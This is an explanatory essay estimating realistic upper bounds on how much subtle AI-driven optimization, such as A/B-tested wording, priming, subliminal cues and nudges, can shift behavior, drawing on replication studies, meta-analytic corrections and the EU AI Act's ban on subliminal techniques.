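# Realistic upper bounds on how far subtle AI optimization can shift human behavior

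## What counts as a subtle change and how its effect is measured

An online shop wants more visitors to press the button that completes a purchase. Its software writes several thousand wordings for the button, shows each one to a random group of visitors, counts the sales and keeps the wording that sells most. The goods, price and terms of sale stay the same, and no visitor learns that the other wordings existed. Marketers call this conversion optimization. Its basic tool is the A/B test, a randomized experiment in which each user sees one of two versions of a product. The same method can serve anyone who wants people to click, donate, sign up or vote.

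Systems like this have been in use for about a decade. In *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation*, Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues (2017) described their company's product, which tests a set of web page designs on live visitors, discards the weak ones and recombines elements of the strong ones. For a site that steers people to online courses, designers supplied nine page elements, including the text and the corners of the button, with two to nine options for each. These options allowed 381,024 possible pages, and the software tested 111 of them in 60 days. With the best design, 8.22% of visitors did what the site wanted, compared with 5.61% with the original page.

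Generative AI now writes the options as well. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Meta of 50 versions of a promotional email. People wrote 10 of them, and a language model produced the other 40 by reworking the human ones, with guidance from a second model trained on the results of earlier tests. Across 5.1 million recipients, the best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human version. The version that the second model ranked first finished 43rd of 50, so the gain depended on writing many candidates and testing them on real recipients.

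### Subtle optimization and its neighbors

Subtle optimization means tuning how something is presented, including its wording, order, color, timing and tone, to change people's behavior through steps they do not notice or do not recognize as influence. The definition covers unrecognized influence because people often see the thing that influences them. For example, a shopper can see that a button is green without knowing that the shop chose green because it led to more sales than forty other colors.

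The definition excludes open argument. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as changing minds with reasons that people can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. A reworded button fits neither description well, because it offers no reason to inspect and need not contain anything false. The definition also excludes lies. A false claim that only two coats remain changes what the shopper believes, and its effect could be far larger than that of a color, so a single figure covering both would not describe either one accurately. Discounts, free delivery and better coats are excluded too, because they change what the shopper gets.

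A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that forbids nothing and leaves prices essentially unchanged. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates nudging from coercion, which restricts a person's options by force, and from manipulation, which impairs the person's reasoning. Many nudges are subtle optimization, but some are not because people recognize them at once, such as a canteen sign that asks diners to take the salad.

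Philosophers have had trouble using hiddenness as a criterion. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that unnoticed influence is everywhere, because people make many ordinary decisions through mental processes they never observe, and that some manipulation happens in plain view. It is also unclear whether the outcome the influencer wants has to stay hidden, or merely the fact that a machine wrote the text. These objections matter a lot for judging whether an influence is wrong, but a rougher test is enough for measuring its size. The test is whether the person, if asked afterwards, would name the change as a reason for acting.

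Real cases can mix changes in content with changes in presentation. Meta's language model was instructed to use different angles, tones, hooks and structures at about the same length, so the 50 emails probably differed in what they said as well as how they said it. Part of the 45.1% may therefore be due to content rather than presentation.

### Three upper bounds

Here, an upper bound is the largest effect that the evidence leaves plausible, not the average effect. Its size depends on what one adds up.

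The narrowest quantity is the effect of one change: one wording against another, with everything else equal. A/B tests measure this directly.

Another measure is the combined effect on one person of everything tuned together, such as the button, the order of the products, the time the email arrives and the tone of the shop's chatbot. If twenty changes each raise the purchase rate by 1% of its current value and compound in full, they raise it by about 22%, for example from 5% to 6.1%. The total may be smaller, because several changes can win over the same hesitant customers, or larger, because some elements work only in combination. Miikkulainen and colleagues built their software to find such combinations, and their best pages paired a colored background with a white button. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average successful test by Airbnb's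 search team raised bookings per visitor by 0.3%, and that 250 tests over a year and a half raised them by 6% altogether.

The effect on a population's total is the average shift per person multiplied by the number of people. A shift of a quarter of a percentage point in the chance of buying is too small to notice in any one shopper, but among 100 million shoppers it amounts to 250,000 purchases. Rival optimizers may push the same people in opposite directions, so the total can be smaller than the multiplication suggests.

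A low bound on one of these quantities does not imply a low bound on the others. The closing section estimates each of them.

### Percentage points, relative lift and Cohen's d

Researchers express results in three units, and the choice of unit can make the same effect look large or negligible. For example, a button might raise the share of people who buy from 5% to 5.25%.

Out of every 10,000 visitors, 525 buy instead of 500, so the purchase rate rises from 5% to 5.25%. The difference between these two percentages is 0.25 percentage points. The relative lift, the change as a share of the starting rate, is 0.25 divided by 5, or 5%. Companies mostly report the relative lift.

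Cohen's d, the standardized effect that psychologists prefer, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual spread between people. For a yes-or-no outcome with a starting rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). At a rate of 5% that is √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.218, so

d = 0.0025 / 0.218 ≈ 0.01.

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. Kohavi and colleagues, several of whom have run testing programs at large technology companies, use the example of a 5% lift on a 5% rate, which raises it to 5.25%, to show how much online testing differs from psychology. Online, that lift is a large win, but its d is a twentieth of the value psychologists call small.

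| Change in the share who act | Percentage points | Relative lift | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 5.25% | 0.25 | 5% | 0.01 |
| 50% to 52.5% | 2.5 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5.61% to 8.22% (the course site) | 2.61 | 47% | 0.11 |

The first two rows have the same relative lift, but the second represents ten times as many people. In the last row, a lift of 47% is still well below what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. No single unit suits every purpose, but percentage points are the most useful for totals because they convert directly into numbers of people.

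Opinion studies often measure people's self-rated agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and report shifts in points. A 5-point shift does not mean that 5% of people changed their minds, let alone their behavior.

### Why reported effects run too high

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the new wording truly raises sales from 5% to 5.25%, and the shop shows the old and the new wording to 10,000 visitors each. Luck alone typically produces a difference of about 0.3 points between two such groups, which is larger than the 0.25-point effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if luck alone would produce a difference at least that large no more than one time in twenty. The test would give a significant result only about once in eight attempts. By the usual sample-size formula, the shop would need roughly 120,000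 visitors per wording to raise that chance to 80%.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach statistical significance. In the shop's small test, a difference must reach about 0.6 points to be significant, so whenever the shop correctly concludes that the new wording works, it overstates the gain more than twofold. Smaller tests exaggerate more. In one test on 919 visits, rounded buttons appeared to produce a 55% lift. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if the true lift were 2%, this test would be expected to exaggerate it by a factor of about 28.

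Picking the best performer from many variants also inflates the measured effect. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 wordings on 10,000 visitors each, and all of them have a true sales rate of 5%. By luck, the best one will show about 5.7% on average. The shop would report a 14% lift, though its true rate would still be 5%. The best wording would show about 5.4% if the shop tested only 20, and about 5.07% if it tested 1,000 on a million visitors each.

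Statisticians call this the winner's curse: the overestimation that results when someone picks the best-looking of many noisy measurements. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give the reason in one line. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the true averages of two versions, and μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ the measured ones, then

E[max(μ̂₁, μ̂₂)] ≥ max(μ₁, μ₂),

where E stands for the average over many repetitions of the experiment. The higher of two noisy numbers is, on average, at least as high as the better version really is. Berman and colleagues keep this overestimate apart from regret, the loss that a firm suffers when noise leads it to adopt a version that is not the best. A firm can choose correctly and still expect too much from its choice.

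Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) that the bias from the winner's curse grows with the noise and with the threshold a result must clear before launch, and shrinks as the true effect grows. The bias is therefore worst for small effects, which are what subtle changes usually produce. Companies also add up the estimates of everything they launched in a year. Because each estimate tends to be too high, the sum is a poor guide to the combined effect on a user.

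Publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published while null results are not, inflates estimates across a whole literature, as the winner's curse does within one company. A meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies of one question, then produces too high an average because it can include only the studies that researchers can find. Kohavi and colleagues cite a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies, using designs with high statistical power. Significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repetitions, and the average effect in the repetitions was half the original size.

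The largest published lift is also the one most likely to be inflated, which makes it an unreliable upper bound. The best remedy is to measure the winning version again on people who played no part in its selection. Miikkulainen and colleagues did so with about 6,500 further visitors and found a lift of 43.5%, close to their first figure, though a test of that size leaves a wide margin of error. Meta's email test was so large that noise can explain little of its 45.1% lift. Both results are far larger than what Kohavi and colleagues have seen in reviewing thousands of tests. They put the typical lift under 1%, and rarely over 2% or 3%. Much of the gap probably comes from what the experimenters changed and what they counted. The two large lifts came from replacing much of a page or a message at once, and Meta counted email opens, which take almost no effort. Lee and colleagues did not report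 whether the winning email led to more sales.

### What people expect AI to achieve

In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (post reproduced in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). In a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he worried about a single model that talks with the whole world and, without anyone intending it, "just subtly convinces you of something" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). Cowen answered that as a professor he finds people "pretty hard to persuade".

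In open conversation, experiments have largely supported Altman's claim. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human experts, including professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations and found the AI systems more persuasive. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations to a charity. After coaching, the human experts matched the AI only when it was limited to human typing speed and message length. The AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster, which is far from a subtle cue, so the result leaves open the question of unnoticed influence.

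Sceptics accept such experiments but doubt that the results carry over to the real world. Simon says that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Tadepalli adds that study participants, unlike voters and social media users, have agreed in advance to listen. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives real-world impressions more weight than experiments and guesses that current AI is between the median person and the median professional in persuasiveness.

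The argument from attention applies only partly to subtle optimization. A political message has to get people's attention first, whereas people who see a button or a list of search results have already come to buy or look something up. But changing the button or the results can affect only the choice in front of them. Changing a button's color will persuade few people to buy a coat they have no use for, and such changes probably work best on people who were close to undecided.

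Opinions differ much more widely than this on "superpersuasion", the power to influence people with words or other signals far more effectively than any human can. They can be divided into five levels.

| Level | What an AI system could get people to do | Main ground for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Accept a well-supported explanation | Almost none; AI already does this |
| Ordinary human | Agree as readily as they would with a good salesperson or a relative | Software cannot offer friendship or status in return |
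| Charismatic leader | Devote their lives to a cause they would not have chosen | Famous leaders may owe more to circumstances than to skill |
| Hypnotic | Act out of character, or follow a leader who addresses millions of people one by one | Tailoring may add little, and hypnosis seems to need willing subjects |
| Complete control | Perform any action on cue | Brains may be too chaotic to predict, and text or sound too narrow a channel to steer them |

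In rough terms, complete control would raise the shop's purchase rate from 5% to 100%, a shift of 95 percentage points, while a 1% lift, already more than a typical A/B test delivers, would raise it from 5% to 5.05%, a shift of 0.05 points. The first shift is 1,900 times as large as the second.

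## Laboratory experiments on cues people do not notice

In psychology, priming means briefly exposing someone to a word, image or idea in the hope that it changes their later behavior without their awareness. If the old claim that priming works were true, and it worked dependably, subtle optimization could have very large effects. For example, an AI system could test thousands of cues on an online shop's visitors and keep the ones that sold the most coats.

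### From an idea to an action

The proposed mechanism starts from semantic priming, a well-established feature of memory. Related ideas are linked, and thinking of one makes the others easier to bring to mind for a short time. In the classic test, as *On the psychology of environmental preferences* describes it, people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters forms a word. They recognize "nurse" faster after seeing "doctor" than after seeing "airplane".

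Social priming adds a second step, from ideas to behavior. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, explain that its proponents expect an activated idea to affect behavior through a "perception-behavior link". For example, words about old age would make people think of slowness, and that thought would make them walk more slowly. In a 1998 experiment of this type, people primed with the word "professor" reportedly did 13% better on a trivia test than people primed with "soccer hooligans".

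The best-known demonstration came from John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows at New York University in 1996. Thirty students unscrambled sentences in what they took to be a language test. Half received words that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle", but none that referred to speed. As each student left, an assistant with a hidden stopwatch timed the walk along 9.75 meters of corridor. Students who had seen the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. In a second run with 30 new students, the two groups averaged 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. In a separate check, only one of 19 students noticed any connection between the words and old age.

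A slowdown of one second in seven is a very large effect for a few words in a puzzle. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who studies replication failures, puts the two results at d = 1.04 and d = 0.79 in *Elderly Priming*, a 2026 post on his blog Replication Index. By convention, a d of 0.8 is considered large.

### Timing the walk again

Sixteen years later, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students, using hidden infrared beams instead of a stopwatch. They translated the words into French and surveyed 80 people to find substitutes for words that did not fit locally. Students who had seen the old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk the hallway and the others took 6.39, a difference that chance could easily explain.

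The team then tested whether the experimenters' own expectations could produce the effect. They recruited ten experimenters and told half that primed people would walk more slowly and half that primed people would walk faster. Each experimenter's first participant was an accomplice who behaved as that experimenter had been told to expect. The experimenters knew which later participants had received the old-age words, and they timed the walks by stopwatch while the beams also recorded them.

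| What the experimenters expected of primed people | Timed by | Old-age words (seconds) | Neutral words (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Infrared beams | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | Infrared beams | 6.07 | 6.01 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |

Experimenters who expected fast walking recorded a speed-up of more than half a second that the beam timings did not confirm, so biased timing alone can create an apparent priming effect. Where experimenters expected slow walking, the primed students did slow down. Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words affect behavior only when something else in the situation, such as the experimenter's manner, suggests the same behavior. That conclusion is shaky because the second experiment had only 50 participants in four groups, making it as small as the studies Doyen and colleagues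 questioned.

Bargh replied that his own experimenters had not known which words a student received. If so, their expectations cannot explain the 1996 result. But that does not explain why the effect was absent in the larger first experiment in Brussels. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to replicate the 1996 study and classifies both as failures.

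Looser replications gave mixed results. Schimmack collected 15 tests of old-age priming published by 2012 and found estimates from about zero to more than one standard deviation. After correcting for unpublished failures, he found an average of d = 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. He calculates that even if 0.42 were the true effect, an experiment on 30 people would reach statistical significance only about one time in five, and two in a row would do so about 4% of the time.

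In 2012 Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, urged Bargh and other leading researchers to settle the matter by running rigorous replications together, but they never did.

### The dispute over the pooled average

Dai, Yang and colleagues looked beyond old-age words in *Priming Behavior* (2023), pooling 351 studies of all sorts of primes, including words about achievement, images of money and reminders of God. The outcomes included task performance, donations and food consumption. The average effect was d = 0.37, which Dai and colleagues call robust and hope will "reassure the field".

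An effect of that size would raise an online shop's purchase rate from 5% to about 13%, whereas Kohavi and colleagues put the typical lift in online tests at under 1%. Buying something is a different outcome from walking down a corridor, but the gap is large enough to justify examining closely where the average comes from.

Dai and colleagues found clear signs of publication bias. Published reports averaged 0.39 and unpublished ones 0.26, and small studies reported larger effects than large ones. One way to correct for this is to fit a line through the results,

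dᵢ = b₀ + b₁ × SEᵢ,

where dᵢ is the effect in study i and SEᵢ its standard error, a measure of how imprecise the study is. The intercept b₀ is then the effect one would expect from a perfectly precise study. This method, called PET, gave 0.15. A variant called PEESE, which uses the square of the standard error, gave 0.29. Statisticians who use the pair usually prefer PEESE when PET finds an effect above zero, because PET then tends to correct too far. Dai and colleagues followed that rule.

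Selection models instead assume that studies without a significant result are less likely to reach the pool, and estimate what the average would have been without that filter. The estimate depends heavily on which results journals are assumed to accept. Under severe selection, it is 0.27 if they accept any significant result, including one that contradicts the theory, and 0.03 if they accept only significant results that support it. Dai and colleagues prefer the first assumption because their pool contains both negative and positive effects.

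Dai and colleagues' best argument uses a third method, which, unlike the selection models, allows for several results coming from one study. If significant results were 10,000 times as likely to be published as others, the average would depend almost entirely on the non-significant results, and it would still be 0.14. They also report that the effect stays above zero with this method when publication is assumed to favor only supportive results. Missing studies alone therefore do not easily explain the whole average.

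However, these corrections adjust for studies missing from the pool, not for choices made within the included studies, such as measuring five outcomes and reporting the one that worked. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data, limits such choices. Only three of the 224 reports in the pool mentioned it. Their 13 effects averaged 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.24.

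Dai and colleagues answer that 13 effects are too few to decide anything. They add that most of these studies were replications, that researchers running replications also have room to choose their methods, and that a failed replication may now be easier to publish than a successful one. The small number is a fair reason for caution, but even the top of that interval is well below 0.37.

Schimmack goes further in *Priming*, another 2026 post on Replication Index, where he argues that an average of selectively published studies inherits their bias, and that an average over such different experiments predicts little about the next one. The spread that Dai and colleagues report supports the second argument. Before any correction for bias, it implies that the true effect of a new prime could lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.15, so an optimizer could not tell in advance whether a given cue would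 help, do nothing or backfire.

His complaint that about 84% of the effects come from primes people could see matters less here, because a visible word still counts as subtle optimization if people don't recognize its influence. The more relevant weakness is that only 38% of the effects come from studies that questioned participants step by step about what they had noticed.

### Close repetitions by independent teams

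Replicating the original experiments avoids much of this argument over corrections. Mac Giolla and colleagues collected 70 close replications of 49 published findings. The replications had 30,372 participants in total, about ten times as many as the originals. The original effects averaged d = 0.72, but only 12 of the 70 replications (17%) found a significant effect in the same direction.

Repetitions succeeded only when the team included an author from the original study. Of these 18 repetitions, 12 succeeded, and the average effect across all 18 was d = 0.40. The 52 repetitions by independent teams had an average effect of d = 0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03.

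The table compares this figure with those of Dai and colleagues. The last column shows what each effect would mean for a choice that people otherwise make half the time.

| Basis of the estimate | Cohen's d | Shift from a 50% rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All pooled studies, uncorrected | 0.37 | 18.5 |
| PEESE correction | 0.29 | 14.5 |
| Selection model, any significant result gets through | 0.27 | 13.5 |
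| PET correction | 0.15 | 7.5 |
| Selection model, only supportive results get through | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Preregistered studies in the pool | 0.02 | 1 |
| Close repetitions by independent teams | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Defenders of priming say that the effects are delicate, and that an independent team may lack the original researchers' skill or work in a culture where the cue means something else. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that more than 160 researchers took part in the independent repetitions, and all of them would have had to miss the right conditions. The 52 results are also evidence against hidden conditions, because chance alone accounts for virtually all of their spread. If the cues had worked in some settings and failed in others, the results would have varied more.

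A preference for publishing failures does not explain the pattern well either. If priming worked and journals had left out the successes, the remaining results should cluster just short of significance. Mac Giolla and colleagues looked for this cluster among all the failed replications and found none.

Even Schimmack accepts that some incidental cues may influence some behavior, but nobody has identified a social prime that works reliably when other researchers test it. For the cues that independent teams have retested, an average effect above about d = 0.03, or 1.5 percentage points on an evenly split choice, is hard to defend. This bound may be too low for cues in general, because researchers tend to repeat findings they already doubt. It may also be too high for commercial use, because a web page has far more distractions than a laboratory.

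### Messages too brief to see

Subliminal advertising tries to sell with words or images that appear too briefly or faintly for people to notice. It became famous in 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen had raised popcorn sales by 57.1% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* recounts that he later admitted to inventing the data. *Subliminal Priming*, a scientific review of the field, still presents his figures as experimental results. Surveys cited in the Red Bull paper found that about 75% of Americans had heard of subliminal messages and that 62% of US adults believed such messages constantly targeted them.

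In 2006, Johan Karremans and colleagues tested whether flashing a brand name could affect which drink people chose. In the procedure described in *Out-of-context and out-of-scope*, participants counted how often a different letter appeared in strings of capital Bs while the screen briefly flashed the name of a drink, Lipton Ice. People who had been shown the name were more likely to choose Lipton Ice afterwards, but only if they were thirsty. At most, the cue steered people who already wanted a drink toward a particular brand, without creating the desire for a drink.

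Even this limited result is uncertain. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* notes that it is hard to prove nobody saw the flashed name in such studies, and a few participants who glimpsed it could produce the whole effect. According to *Subliminal Priming*, later work on consumers has given conflicting results, with some researchers finding no reliable evidence for the stronger claims.

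The Red Bull paper cites a pooled correlation of about r = 0.06 for subliminal persuasion, which is a d of about 0.12 with two groups of equal size. An effect of that size would shift an evenly split choice between two drinks from 50% to about 56%. This is a generous figure for real advertising, because in a typical experiment people stare at a screen and choose soon after the flash.

### Why faster responses do not mean more sales

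Hidden cues can measurably affect simple mental tasks. In a typical experiment, a word appears for a few hundredths of a second, and a pattern called a mask replaces it before people can read it. They then respond slightly faster to a related word. Dai and colleagues cite a 2009 meta-analysis that put the effect of such cues on how people process words at d = 0.80. Schimmack warns that this literature also has replication problems and that participants may not have been unaware of the cues. Still, the basic finding has far more support than social priming.

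The d of 0.80 describes a very narrow outcome, typically a difference of milliseconds in a response that the experimenter has already asked for. Without the cue, the person would have given the same answer slightly later. The standardized effect can be large because response times, averaged over many trials, vary little for reasons other than the cue.

A purchase or a vote differs greatly from these laboratory tasks because nobody has told the person to act, and the decision may come days after the cue. By then, price, habit, need and party loyalty will have had far more influence than a flashed word. The cue is also weak. Doyen and colleagues cite neuroscience research suggesting that a word sets off widespread brain activity only when the stimulus is strong and the person attends to it. Masking weakens the stimulus, and hiding it keeps the person from attending to it. An optimizer that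 makes the cue strong enough to matter therefore also makes people more likely to notice it.

Image changes that a computer calculates in order to alter how people see a picture are a separate technique, which a later section covers.

### The EU ban on subliminal techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission's original proposal did not cover manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the European Parliament pressed to add them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

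The ban applies only if a technique meets three conditions. It must aim to materially distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. And it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Intent is not required. Evans and Nance note in *Prohibited practices under the AI Act* that violations can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

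The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission published its interpretation, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes these guidelines as non-binding on its page *Prohibited practices*. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and left the clause on subliminal techniques in place. *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package*, by the law firm ECIJA, reports that the amendment added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate material made without the consent of the person shown. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

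The Act does not define "subliminal techniques", so the term's interpretation depends largely on the guidelines' examples. According to the law firm Wiggin, these include hidden images that "may still be processed by the brain and influence behaviour". The experiments support the claim that the brain can process hidden cues, since masked words do affect simple responses. Their evidence that such cues influence behaviour is at most a small nudge toward a drink that thirsty people might have chosen anyway. None of the experiments described here shows a hidden cue leading anyone to a significantly harmful decision, which is the kind of case the ban requires.

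Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that virtual reality or brain-machine interfaces could make such techniques easier to use because they give more control over what a person perceives. A headset would make it easier to show someone a cue, but it would not by itself make an unnoticed word matter more to their decision.

An older EU rule against subliminal advertising on television and other audiovisual media has no comparable harm test. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications.

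Most subtle optimization falls outside the AI Act's ban. A green button is visible and deceives nobody, and buying a coat rarely causes significant harm. The recital also states that common and lawful commercial practices, including advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban's wording on manipulative and deceptive techniques is likely to matter more in practice than its wording on subliminal ones, because a false statement about price or stock can change a decision without a hidden image.

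## Trials of nudges and what remains after correcting for unpublished results

Trials of nudges have included far more people than trials of primes, and many measure real actions, such as paying a fine or getting a vaccine. Many of these nudges count as subtle optimization, because few people would name the wording of a tax reminder as a reason they paid.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies with about 450 effects and over two million participants. They first reported an average effect size of d = 0.45 and later revised it to 0.43. For a choice that people otherwise make half the time, 0.43 means a shift of more than 21 percentage points. One of the largest experiments they describe, with more than 600,000 US households, found a much smaller effect. Households that regularly received letters comparing their energy use with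 their neighbors' cut it by 2% on average.

The small studies in the pool reported larger effects than the big ones, a common sign of publication bias. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the true average would be 0.31 if the bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe. They found only partial support for severe bias and kept 0.43 as their main result.

### How statisticians correct for missing trials

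Selective publication can make a nudge look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 teams each test a reworded letter that raises the share of people who pay by 2 percentage points, and chance typically moves each team's result up or down by 2 points. A result must reach about 3.9 points to be statistically significant. About 170 teams reach that threshold, with an average result of 5 points, while the other 830 average 1.4. If journals publish every significant result but only one in ten of the others, the roughly 250 published trials average 3.8 points, nearly twice the true effect.

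To undo this, statisticians first estimate how strong the filter was. Without a filter, the number of trials should not drop suddenly just below the threshold for significance. If it does, the missing trials probably stayed in a drawer. Each published trial then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of publication:

corrected average = Σ(dᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ),

where dᵢ is the result of trial i and pᵢ is the chance that a trial with such a result appears in print. In the example, each of the 83 published failures counts ten times, and the average returns to 2 points. Real selection models also estimate how much the true effects differ from one nudge to another. They look for the combination of average, spread and filter that would most probably have produced the published results. The weak spot is that a few published failures have to stand in for all the missing ones.

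### Two replies in the same journal

In July 2022 the journal that had published the meta-analysis printed two replies based on the same data. One, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022), combined selection models with PET and PEESE, the line-fitting corrections that Dai and colleagues had used on priming. It gave the most weight to the models that predicted the data best. The table shows its results as Cohen's d, with 95% intervals in brackets.

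| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, using only each study's most precise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information, such as comparisons with neighbors | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |
| Structure, meaning how the options are arranged | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |

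The reply's title sounds more conclusive than its results are. Across all nudges, the data fit an average effect of exactly zero about as well as a nonzero one, so they don't settle whether nudges work on average. The evidence is clearly against an average effect only for information and assistance nudges. Structure nudges, which include defaults, could still have a sizable average effect.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections. A selection model gave an average effect of −0.01, averaging only the studies with adequate statistical power gave 0.07, and filling in presumed missing studies gave 0.08. They emphasized the variation more than these averages. Under severe publication bias, 95% of the effects would lie within 1.00 of an average of 0.08, so some nudges would work very well and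 others would backfire badly.

Preregistered trials offer a check that needs no correction model. A later review, *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), reports that they average d = 0.23, about half the original figure but well above the corrected ones. Teams can still leave disappointing preregistered trials unpublished, so 0.23 may also be somewhat high.

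### One average for unlike nudges

All of these figures average the effects of very different interventions. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on their blog Data Colada, looked up the most extreme studies in the pool. The largest effect among the food studies, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more baked pasta on days when the portions were 50% larger. The smallest, −0.24, came from an online survey about an imaginary restaurant whose menu listed the vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The average of the two, 1.42, is no use for predicting the effect of either change.

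They also doubt the corrected averages. They argue that the true average could be zero only if the large effects of changes such as defaults were unreal or other nudges backfired just as strongly. Publication bias can also make the published average too low, since researchers may not bother to test a nudge that everybody already expects to have a large effect.

Maier's group answered in *Rejoinder*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. They agreed that nobody should ideally pool such different nudges, and said that they had reused the pool as Mertens and colleagues had assembled it. With hindsight, they would have written "no overall evidence" in their title. But they defended averages as protection against being fooled by a single striking study. Their example is an experiment that texted bedtime reminders to teenagers. It found no effect on sleep overall but a very large one, d = 1.18,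 among the 20 white participants, and only this result entered the pool. A standard formula shows how far to trust it:

weight on the study = τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where τ is the spread of true effects among similar nudges and SE is the study's standard error. With τ at 0.117 and SE at about 0.5, the study gets a weight of about 5%, and the other 95% goes to the average for assistance nudges, which is close to zero. The best guess for the reminders falls from 1.18 to 0.07.

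This argument is the more useful of the two for setting an upper bound, because extreme results in small studies are mostly luck. The pasta result was not luck, but the head of the laboratory that ran the study told Data Colada that it involved no nudge. Still, Data Colada is right that an average can't show how well a particular nudge works.

### The best nudge and the average nudge

An optimizer does not deploy the average nudge. It tries many and keeps the best, so its gain depends on how far the best nudges lie above the average. If true effects follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation τ, one nudge in twenty has an effect larger than

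μ + 1.645τ.

Maier's group estimated τ, the standard deviation of true effects across studies, at 0.375 before correcting for publication bias and 0.321 afterwards. Because τ changes little, the correction removes nine tenths of the average effect but less than half of the effect size that one in twenty nudges would exceed, which falls from about 1.05 to 0.57. An effect of 0.57 would move an evenly split choice by about 28 percentage points.

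That estimate is too high for a shop or an app, because the spread covers everything from insurance defaults to canteen menus, and a coat seller cannot use all of those. Szaszi and colleagues add that publication bias may explain much of the spread if it was stronger for some kinds of study than for others.

Schimmack continues the dispute over the spread in *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a September 2026 post on Replication Index. He points out that 91% of the effects in the pool are positive. A bell curve centered near zero requires almost as many negative true effects as positive ones, so the corrections have to assume that researchers hid many backfiring nudges. He thinks the data would fit equally well if few nudges backfire, most do very little and a minority work well. He averages only the positive part of each fitted curve and gets 0.26 for the model of Maier's group and 0.44 for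 a selection model like that of Szaszi and colleagues. His own method, which uses only the positive results, gives 0.37 (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60).

The 0.26 and 0.44 do not show that nudging works on average, because half of any bell curve centered on zero lies above zero, and that half always has a positive average. But they are relevant to an optimizer that can identify and drop every nudge that backfires. It is left with the positive half, so 0.26 describes its average nudge better than 0.04 does. Identifying the nudges that backfire takes large trials on the people concerned.

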